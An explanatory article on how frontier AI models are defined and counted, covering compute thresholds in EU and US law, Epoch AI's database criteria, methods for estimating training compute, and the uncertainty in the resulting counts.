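# Counting frontier AI models and forecasting how many will be released

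## What counts as a frontier model

A frontier AI model is, loosely, one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no agreed definition, and the number of frontier models depends heavily on which definition is used. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that in April 2025, two publicly available models had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and about 30 had taken more than 10^25. A month later, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23. All of these numbers are based on a public database of AI models from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

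Regulators need counts of frontier models to plan their staffing. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates how many models its rules cover may fail to build the capacity to apply those rules, or may burden far more companies than it meant to. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, also need the counts to plan staffing, because each new model needs its own round of tests. Forecasters use the counts to judge how many developers are competing at the frontier and whether few or many will be able to build the largest systems.

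### Compute, training runs and years

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP per second is a different quantity, which measures a chip's speed. Training compute totals are so large that researchers compare them by order of magnitude, meaning a factor of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is one order of magnitude above 10^24.

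The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give 10^23 FLOP as the typical compute used to train a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, which produced xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

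Developers build a large model in stages. In the base training run, which the Commission calls the "large pre-training run", the model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. Further training then turns it into a chatbot, a coding assistant or a system that reasons at length before answering. One base run can yield many products, which causes much of the difficulty in counting models.

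A count also depends on the period it covers. An annual count is the number of qualifying models released within one year, and a cumulative count is the number released up to a given date. Epoch AI's figures of two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and over 40 in 2023 are annual counts. A cumulative count above a fixed amount of compute can only rise, even in a year when releases slow down, so a rising cumulative line is weak evidence that releases are speeding up. Kumar and Manning forecast cumulative totals for the end of 2028, while Epoch AI gives totals "by 2030", meaning the start of that year, so the two dates are one year apart, not two.

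### Fixed thresholds and the laws that use them

The simplest definition is a fixed threshold of training compute. Epoch AI labels models above 10^23 FLOP "large-scale", European law's heaviest duties for AI models start at 10^25, and American lawmakers have favoured 10^26.

With a fixed compute threshold, developers can tell before training whether a planned model will exceed it, because they allocate computing resources in advance. Outsiders can also compare counts from different years using the same definition. But a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier as the largest training runs grow. The largest known run used 5×10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times a threshold of 10^25 and 5,000 times a threshold of 10^23. A count of models above 10^23 FLOP in 2026 therefore measures how common large models have become and has little to do with the frontier.

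The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is applied using two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a model is a "general-purpose AI model" if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which is still the figure in the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so forecasting how many models the Act will cover in 2029 also requires predicting what the Commission will do.

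A count of models above 10^25 FLOP is also not the same as a count of models covered by the Act. Kumar and Manning pointed out that the Act does not cover a model available only in China. In April 2025 they also thought it unclear whether the rules would cover image and video generators or models already on sale. The European Commission has since included text-to-image and text-to-video models in its criterion, and its *General FAQ* gives providers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines are its own reading of the Act, which only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret authoritatively.

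In the United States, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute. The Biden administration used it in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules issued in January 2025. Under those rules, according to Kumar and Manning, models above 10^26 FLOP became "controlled models". The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, so earlier forecasts of how many models it would cover no longer refer to a rule in force. State laws still use the threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January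 2027, also uses 10^26.

A model at 5×10^25 FLOP is thus presumptively a systemic-risk model in Brussels and no frontier model at all in Sacramento.

### Definitions that move with the frontier

Other definitions use a threshold that rises as models grow. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the fields of its database, defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the top five by training compute on its release date. The ranking covers all models released up to that day, so a year can add more than five frontier models, or none if no new model uses enough compute to enter the top five. Epoch AI marks 138 of the 3,731 models in the database as frontier.

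Epoch AI set the cut-off at the top ten in the July 2026 version of its database and had lowered it to the top five by the autumn. A series downloaded before the change will therefore show more frontier models per year than one downloaded after it, even though developers released the same models. A forecaster who uses the flag should note the download date or rebuild the ranking from the compute figures.

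Ranking models by compute keeps the definition equally strict in 2016 and 2026 and doesn't require choosing a FLOP threshold. But the ranking has to be complete, and Epoch AI has a compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models. If a very large model has no estimate, a smaller one wrongly enters the top five. A late estimate can also change whether models released months earlier count as frontier models.

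A frontier-relative threshold selects models by how close their compute is to that of the largest model so far, rather than by rank. The common version includes every model within one order of magnitude of the largest, meaning those with more than a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected" threshold, and Epoch AI uses the same 10% line for models "near the frontier".

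A line set at a tenth of the largest model's compute can jump when a single model is released, as it did in February 2025. Until then, the largest released model with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0×10^25 FLOP, which put the line at 5.0×10^24. Then xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, which raised the line to 4.6×10^25. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week later at an estimated 3.4×10^25, fell below the new line, although it was almost seven times above the old one.

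This threshold appeals to regulators because it rises as the field grows, which keeps the number of qualifying models manageable. But a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will qualify, since that depends on what its rivals release first. The count also depends heavily on the compute estimate for a single model. If Grok-3 had taken half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the threshold would have been 2.3×10^25 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have counted.

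### Notability, records and labels

Models can also be classified by tests other than training compute. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets at least one of several criteria, most of which concern the model's influence or performance. The two main compute-based forecasts of model counts both draw on these notable models, so the criteria matter even for counts based on compute. The criteria have changed at least twice. They differ between Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* from early 2024, the list that Kumar and Manning reproduced in April 2025, and Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page from June 2026.

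| Criterion | Early 2024 | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 5,000 |
| Training cost (2023 dollars) | none | over $1 million | over $1 million or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater |
| Use | "significant use" | over 1 million monthly users | over 1 million monthly users |
| Performance | state of the art on a recognised benchmark | state of the art | state of the art |
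| History | historical relevance | indisputable historical significance | historical significance equivalent to the other criteria |
| Staff discretion | not listed | not listed | listed |

The date of the latest change is uncertain. A note in Epoch AI's May 2025 report still refers to 1,000 citations, so Epoch AI probably raised the threshold between then and June 2026. Its *Changelog* has no entry for the change. The questions-and-answers text beside the database still gave 1,000 citations in autumn 2026, although Epoch AI had already updated the definition of a frontier model on the same page. The *Inclusion* page is more detailed and a better guide to current practice, but a careful user would also check the database entries.

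The new cost clause matters more than the citation threshold for anyone counting large models. It takes effect once the most expensive model has cost over $100 million, because 1% of that cost then exceeds the old flat threshold of $1 million. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) puts the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the clause is already in effect. If the most expensive model cost $300 million, a model must cost $3 million to qualify on cost alone. Notability now depends partly on the cost of the most expensive model, and the cost threshold will keep rising. The new wording alone could cause a dip in the number of notable models after 2025, and it is unclear from the changelog whether Epoch AI applied that wording to older entries.

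A notability criterion includes influential models of any size, even those whose developers disclose nothing about training. It works poorly for recent models, because citations take years to accumulate, and for models well below the frontier, many of which never become notable. Of the at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, Epoch AI classed 156 as notable. Almost all of the largest models are notable, because their cost qualifies them.

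A model can also be defined as frontier, regardless of its training compute, if its score on a capability index is the highest so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into a single score. This definition matches what most people mean by "advanced", and it works for models whose training compute is secret. But it is very strict. A model one point behind the leader is not counted, even if it beats everything that existed a month earlier, and if two models are equally good, only the first one released counts. The count also depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

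The developer's own label is the easiest test to apply and the least reliable. Companies use "frontier" in marketing, but may have reasons to avoid it where it brings regulation. The first version of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, the safety document released with the model in February 2025, said that GPT-4.5 was the company's largest language model and that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI removed the second statement from a later version, which would have changed a count based on labels.

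### Compute as a proxy for capability

Definitions based on compute assume that models trained with more compute are more capable. The European Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and its guidelines include several counterexamples. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech would produce text and be well above the 10^23 threshold, but it would not be a general-purpose model because its task is narrow. The Commission also allows that a model below the threshold can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

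A more serious objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it takes in more capable systems every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute. Epoch AI cites estimates of this algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 times per year, which compounds to a factor of between 6 and 150 over three years. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 might therefore match a 2023 model trained with anywhere from 6×10^25 to 1.5×10^27 FLOP. A new model just under the threshold can be more capable than an older one far above it.

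Reasoning models further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Systems such as OpenAI's o1 do better on difficult problems because they use extra compute while answering, and their training compute may not reflect this improvement. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to infer the training compute of o1 and its successors from benchmark scores, as it normally does for models whose developers don't disclose it.

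One argument for using compute is that no better measure is as easy to use. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure, and providers can estimate it fairly easily before the model exists. Benchmark scores come later, and benchmarks go out of date. Compute is also a better proxy than its critics sometimes suggest, at least among models of similar age and type. When Epoch AI tested its method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly small given that compute varies by several orders of magnitude.

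The EU AI Act uses its compute threshold only as a first filter. A model is classed as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that level to rise over time. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model qualifies. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue, using actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and cannot base its case on a promise of good safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the relevant annex include compute, the number of parameters, the data set, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

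This answer works well for a regulator, who can examine each model the filter catches, but it helps a forecaster much less. A forecast of how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP has no second stage of review, so the filter's false positives and false negatives go uncorrected. It is best read as a forecast of how many large training runs will take place, which is only a rough guide to how many highly capable models there will be.

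The data are also somewhat circular, because some compute estimates are based partly on performance. Without direct information about GPT-4.1's training, Epoch AI lists it as above 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. A count based on such estimates partly measures capability, so counts by compute and by capability cannot serve as independent checks on each other.

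### One model or several

Whatever the threshold, the count depends on what is treated as one model. Epoch AI's forecast counts base training runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Because R1 was made by further training V3, Epoch AI counts the two as one model from 2024. A count by product name would add R1, which attracted worldwide attention, to the 2025 total.

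Epoch AI leaves out variants because they are numerous and difficult to track, though it admits that some could be significant in their own right. R1 is an obvious candidate. As developers put more of their effort into the stages after the base run, a count of base runs will miss more of what is new.

The European Commission defines a similar unit for legal purposes. It treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and counts everything the same provider later does to that model as part of the same model. According to its FAQ, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For example, anyone can download and adapt Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. An outside company would have to use about 1.3×10^25 FLOP to modify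 it before counting as the provider of a new model, and that amount alone exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute, the cutoff is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Because these cutoffs are so high, outside modifications should add few models to the European total for now.

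A model that is trained further may not count as a new model, but the additional compute still adds to the original model's total. Epoch AI, the AI Act and SB 53 all include later training in a model's compute. For example, a base run of 9×10^24 FLOP followed by 2×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning brings a model above 10^25 FLOP, and this may happen long after its first release. The Commission therefore tells providers to keep monitoring compute throughout a model's life.

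Even a clear counting rule is hard to apply with incomplete information. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP is not supposed to count releases separately if they were built on top of another such model. Yet it has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and Epoch AI describes o1 and o3 as likely built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published which model that was, but if it was GPT-4o itself, the list counts one base training run three times.

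### Counting OpenAI's releases of 2025

The number of models OpenAI released in 2025 depends heavily on the counting method. Counting by product name and including only general-purpose language models gives 14: o3-mini in January; GPT-4.5 in February; GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o3 and o4-mini in April; GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the publicly downloadable gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August; GPT-5.1 in November; and GPT-5.2 in December. Adding coding models such as GPT-5-Codex, "pro" versions such as o3-pro, and image and video generators would bring the total above 20.

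Counting base training runs gives a smaller number, but the public record is too thin to complete the count. GPT-4.5 counts as one because OpenAI presented it as the product of a larger base run. The two gpt-oss models count as two more because OpenAI's model card reports separate training times for them. For the other 11 names, we can only make guesses of varying quality. If o3 was built on GPT-4o, its base run dates from 2024 and adds nothing to the count. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 may share one base run, which might predate 2025, or have one each. The smaller versions may have their own runs or be compressed from larger models. The total is therefore at least three and could be several times higher.

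Epoch AI lists three OpenAI models above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the first half of 2025: GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3. Only GPT-4.5 has a numerical estimate, 6.4×10^25, and Epoch AI marks the other two as speculative. It considers o3-mini and o4-mini probably below the threshold because they are small. From the second half, gpt-oss-120b is almost certainly below the threshold too. OpenAI reports 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips, and even at the chip's full 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, that much training comes to 7.6×10^24 FLOP. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 could raise the year's total to six if each exceeds the threshold and counts as a separate model. Under a strict base-run rule, the total could fall below three because o3 might not count. At the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, no OpenAI model on the mid-2025 list has an estimate high enough to qualify.

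Counting notable models gives yet another result. Epoch AI estimates that training at the scale of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, so GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 all qualify as notable on cost if Epoch AI is right about their compute. GPT-5 qualifies on use because it became the standard model in ChatGPT. The written criteria leave room for judgement about other models. Both o3-mini and o4-mini probably had more than a million monthly users, but Epoch AI prefers to include the version in a model family that used the most compute, and adds others only if they are notable in their own right.

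Whether gpt-oss-120b counts as a frontier model depends on the edition of the criteria. Its training cost roughly $4 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That exceeds the flat April 2025 threshold of $1 million. Under the June 2026 wording, it meets the threshold only if no earlier model had cost more than about $400 million, and developers do not publish such figures.

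## Compiling a count from announcements and datasets

To count frontier models, a researcher has to find candidates, decide whether each one is a new model, estimate its training compute, rate how confident they are in that estimate, and add up the models that qualify. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP is a useful example because the institute explains how it searched and why it included each of the 33 models on the mid-2025 version. In late November 2026, the list still ended with releases from about May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's video generator Veo 3.

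### Finding candidates

Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, where developers publish models for anyone to use. It looked hardest at companies known to have enough chips to train models at this scale, and exhaustively reviewed recent releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers in its database only briefly. Five of the 33 models it found are from Anthropic, which is not among those seven companies, so a brief check is evidently enough to find a well-known developer's models.

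Leaderboards help find large models from less well-known developers. Epoch AI looked at scores on MMLU, MATH and GPQA, which test general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science, and at two public rankings, Chatbot Arena and HELM. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese developers, Epoch AI used a lower bar on the rankings CompassRank and CompassArena, and examined every model that outscored those known to be just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B.

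This screen lets through more small models every year. Because of algorithmic progress, a small model from 2026 can easily match GPT-4 from 2023, and someone then has to estimate its compute and discard it. Missing a large model is a rarer error but harder to correct. A model that performs badly for its size still counts towards a compute threshold, but if its developer is obscure and publishes no training details, none of the three searches is likely to find it.

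Image and video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with models whose compute it knew, using people's preferences between outputs and what it knew of each developer's hardware. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 produced better video than Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI and Google also had more than enough hardware for a training run of that size, so Epoch AI listed both models. It listed no image generators. Recraft V3 ranked near the top for image generation in mid-2025, although its developer probably couldn't afford 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that good image generation doesn't require that much compute. Epoch AI also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models at this scale and found none.

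After finding a candidate, the researcher has to decide whether it is a new model. Under Epoch AI's rule, a model is new if it had its own base training run. The database has a field for the base model that a later model was built from, but Epoch AI has filled it in for only 709 of 3,731 entries. A blank field can mean that the model is original or that its origin is unknown, so counting base runs requires reading the notes on individual entries.

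The researcher also has to check whether the developer has released the model. Epoch AI's list covers "publicly disclosed" models, and one of them, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI added it. A count of only released models would have included at most 32.

### Counting operations

The simplest source of a compute figure is the developer. Inflection reported 1.0×10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 in its announcement, and Epoch AI used that number. The units of a reported figure still need checking, because some developers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, whereas *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, counts it as two FLOP. A report of 6×10^24 "operations" could therefore mean 1.2×10^25 FLOP and put the model above the threshold.

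Most developers don't report a total, so someone has to calculate it. If the number of parameters and the amount of training data are known, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. In the forward pass, the model processes each token by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the results, which takes about two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much compute, so training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the total rises in proportion.

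Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so training it took about 2.43×10^12 FLOP per token. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which it calculated from parameters and data, implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

The formula needs a correction for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters. For example, a model that uses 40 billion of its 600 billion parameters for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens has a training compute of 3.6×10^24 FLOP. Counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4×10^25 FLOP, which is fifteen times too much and would wrongly place the model well above 10^25.

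### Counting chips and time

The other direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run actually achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 whose developer reported roughly 2,500 days of work on Nvidia V100 chips. A V100 can do 1.25×10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

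2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25×10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10^21 FLOP

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. By the same calculation, reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a month. It takes 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation and 9.4 million at 30%. If a developer reports 7 million chip-hours and nothing else, its model could be above or below the threshold.

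Numerical precision can matter even more than utilisation. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format can double or halve the compute estimate. The gap could be larger on older chips. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers didn't say what precision they used, so Epoch AI considers its compute uncertain by a factor of four.

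Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information for both methods, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. Its database has a utilisation figure based on useful computation for only 63 models. When developers publish good information, the two methods agree closely. Meta reported using 1,720,320 A100 GPU-hours to train Llama 2-70B, which at 40% utilisation comes to 7.7×10^23 FLOP. The model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the operations formula gives 8.4×10^23 FLOP, about 9% more, a difference that would rarely affect a count.

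Estimates for closed models usually start from much weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Mistral Large by dividing its known training cost by the rental price of chips at Scaleway, a French cloud provider. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it derived a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP from comments by Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". The range spans almost an order of magnitude, and its lower end is just above the threshold.

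### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer reveals neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that would typically produce the unknown model's score. It does this for every benchmark on which the model has a score and takes the median of the estimates.

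A curve fitted to inefficient old models would greatly overestimate how much compute an efficient new model had used to reach its high scores. Epoch AI expected the closed models it was estimating, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be more efficient than Llama 3, so it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method by removing models with known compute from the data, refitting the curves, and estimating the removed models' compute from their scores. It did this for single models and for the Llama 3 family as a group.

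| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

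The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0, which is a problem for a count with a sharp cut-off. In two of the seven tests, a model below 10^25 FLOP was estimated to be above it. No model above the cut-off was estimated to be below it, but seven tests are too few to show how often each kind of mistake happens.

Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, because the extra compute they use while answering would make the curves overestimate their training compute. It also didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is newer than the models behind the curves and so probably needed less compute to reach the same scores. It gives no number in these cases. It listed o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they seemed either to be at least as capable as earlier models above the threshold or to be built on models that were,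 and because their developers had enough hardware.

The database records the estimation method for each model, so anyone studying how compute affects performance can leave out the estimates that came from benchmarks.

### From uncertain estimates to a number

Epoch AI marks 9 of its 33 models as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Eight of the speculative ones have no numerical estimate. It also found 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out, including the video generators Kling and Seedance. The total therefore depends on how much evidence the person counting requires.

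| Models included | Count |
|---|---|
| High-precision estimates only | 9 |
| High- and low-precision estimates | 23 |
| Epoch AI's full list | 33 |
| Full list and all models not ruled out | 55 |

Neither extreme is a reasonable estimate of the true number. A count of 9 would leave out GPT-4 and every Claude and Gemini model, and a count of 55 would be right only if Epoch AI were wrong about all 22 models it thinks are too small.

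Suppose a benchmark-based estimate puts a model at 1.5×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold of 10^25. An error of average size, a factor of 2.2, would mean the true figure is either 6.8×10^24, in which case the model shouldn't count, or 3.3×10^25. Even an overestimate by a factor of 1.5 would put the true figure at the threshold. If errors have that average size, are equally likely in both directions and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-three chance that the model is really below the threshold.

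Under the same assumptions, the chance that a model doesn't belong on the list is about one in five for GPT-4 Turbo, at 2.2×10^25 FLOP, and about 3% for GPT-4.5, at 6.4×10^25. The estimates for seven models on the list appear to come mainly from benchmark scores, and adding up their chances suggests that about one of them doesn't belong. The real risk may be higher. Five of the seven errors in Epoch AI's test were overestimates, and because small models outnumber large ones, more models are just below the threshold, where they could be overestimated, than just above it, where they could be underestimated. But Epoch AI has supporting evidence for some of the seven models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which is about what a run at this scale costs.

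Some entries are so close to the threshold that whether they count depends on a single judgement. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch AI listed the model at 1.0×10^25 because it outperformed Inflection-2 and so presumably used at least as much compute. That figure qualifies only because Epoch AI includes models with "at least" 10^25 FLOP, whereas the AI Act's presumption applies to models with more than 10^25.

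Epoch AI uses a different set of grades for the database as a whole. A "confident" entry should be correct within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. Going by the grade alone, one can be fairly sure that a model is above 10^25 FLOP if its estimate is at least 3×10^25 for a confident entry, 10^26 for a likely one or 3.1×10^26 for a speculative one. This test is cautious because the grade describes the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and data), so the compute figure may be better than the grade implies. The database grades also don't match the labels on the list of 33. GPT-4 is labelled low-precision on the list, but the guide uses it as an example of a speculative estimate.

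A better way to count is to give each model a probability of being above the threshold and add up the probabilities. If, for illustration, each of the 33 listed models has an 85% chance of qualifying and each of the 22 uncertain ones has a 20% chance, the expected count is 28 + 4.4, or about 32. This is close to the published total because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the errors were independent, there would be a 90% chance that the true number is between 28 and 37. The range should be wider, because Epoch AI used the same curves for several models, and an error in the curves would shift all of those estimates in the same direction. The copy of the database on DataHub, a site that republishes datasets, has columns for the upper and lower bounds of each compute estimate, which would be a better basis for the probabilities than a guess.

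The count above 10^26 FLOP is smaller, so it depends even more on individual models. On the mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 (4.6×10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10^26) have estimates that high. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP, so whether the count is one or two depends on a single speculative estimate.

### Falling disclosure and the closed models of 2026

All of these methods depend on information that developers are publishing less often. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only 4 had open-source training code. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for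 three years, but Stanford HAI thinks these figures understate the real growth because the leading developers have stopped reporting theirs.

Stanford HAI is more optimistic about compute, which it says "can be estimated independently". This is true in principle, but the estimates need the same missing information. Counting operations requires parameter counts and dataset sizes, and the hardware method is guesswork without the number of chips and the training time. Estimating compute from benchmark scores doesn't work for reasoning models. Stanford HAI itself says it can't fully substantiate its recent comparison of American and Chinese training compute, because American developers haven't reported their figures.

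OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, including all ten with speculative estimates but none of the nine with high-precision ones. The best-known companies' models are therefore the hardest to count, and the most reliable data come from Chinese developers and companies such as Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

Hardly any public estimates exist for the size of the training runs behind the closed models of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI's online summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, and it does not appear to have published a figure for any closed model released in 2026. Training runs may have kept growing, but nobody outside the companies has enough evidence to say how large they are.

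Informal estimates fill some of the gap. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as "Spud" each took about 10^27 FLOP to train. It assumes that a company devotes 300 megawatts of data-centre power to one training run. That would supply about 200,000 H100 chips, which together can do 4×10^20 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. Running them for three months at 40% utilisation would give 1.3×10^27 FLOP.

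The arithmetic is sound, but the power, the training time and the precision are all assumptions. With a third of the power, two months of training and 16-bit numbers, the result would be about 1.4×10^26 FLOP, a ninth as much. Both results are above 10^26, so a count using the American threshold would include the models either way. A frontier-relative count is much more sensitive, because a single informal estimate could more than double its threshold. The line at a tenth of the largest model is 5×10^25 FLOP if that model is Grok 4, but it would be 1.3×10^26 if a model took 1.3×10^27.

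Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) introduces estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. A developer's total hardware limits how much compute any of its training runs can use. A company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, for example, could do at most about 1.5×10^27 FLOP in three months at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, even if it stopped all other work. Such a limit can rule out an exaggerated claim, but it can't show how the company divided its chips between one large run, several smaller ones and its customers.

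### The European Commission's list

An official list could settle some of these questions, since developers know how much compute they used. Article 52(6) of the AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website, requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The providers' duty to notify the Commission took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. So the Commission should already have much of the information it needs.

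No such list seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission published a different list in the summer, which names more than 180 organisations that signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. That list doesn't name models, and signing the code doesn't depend on training compute.

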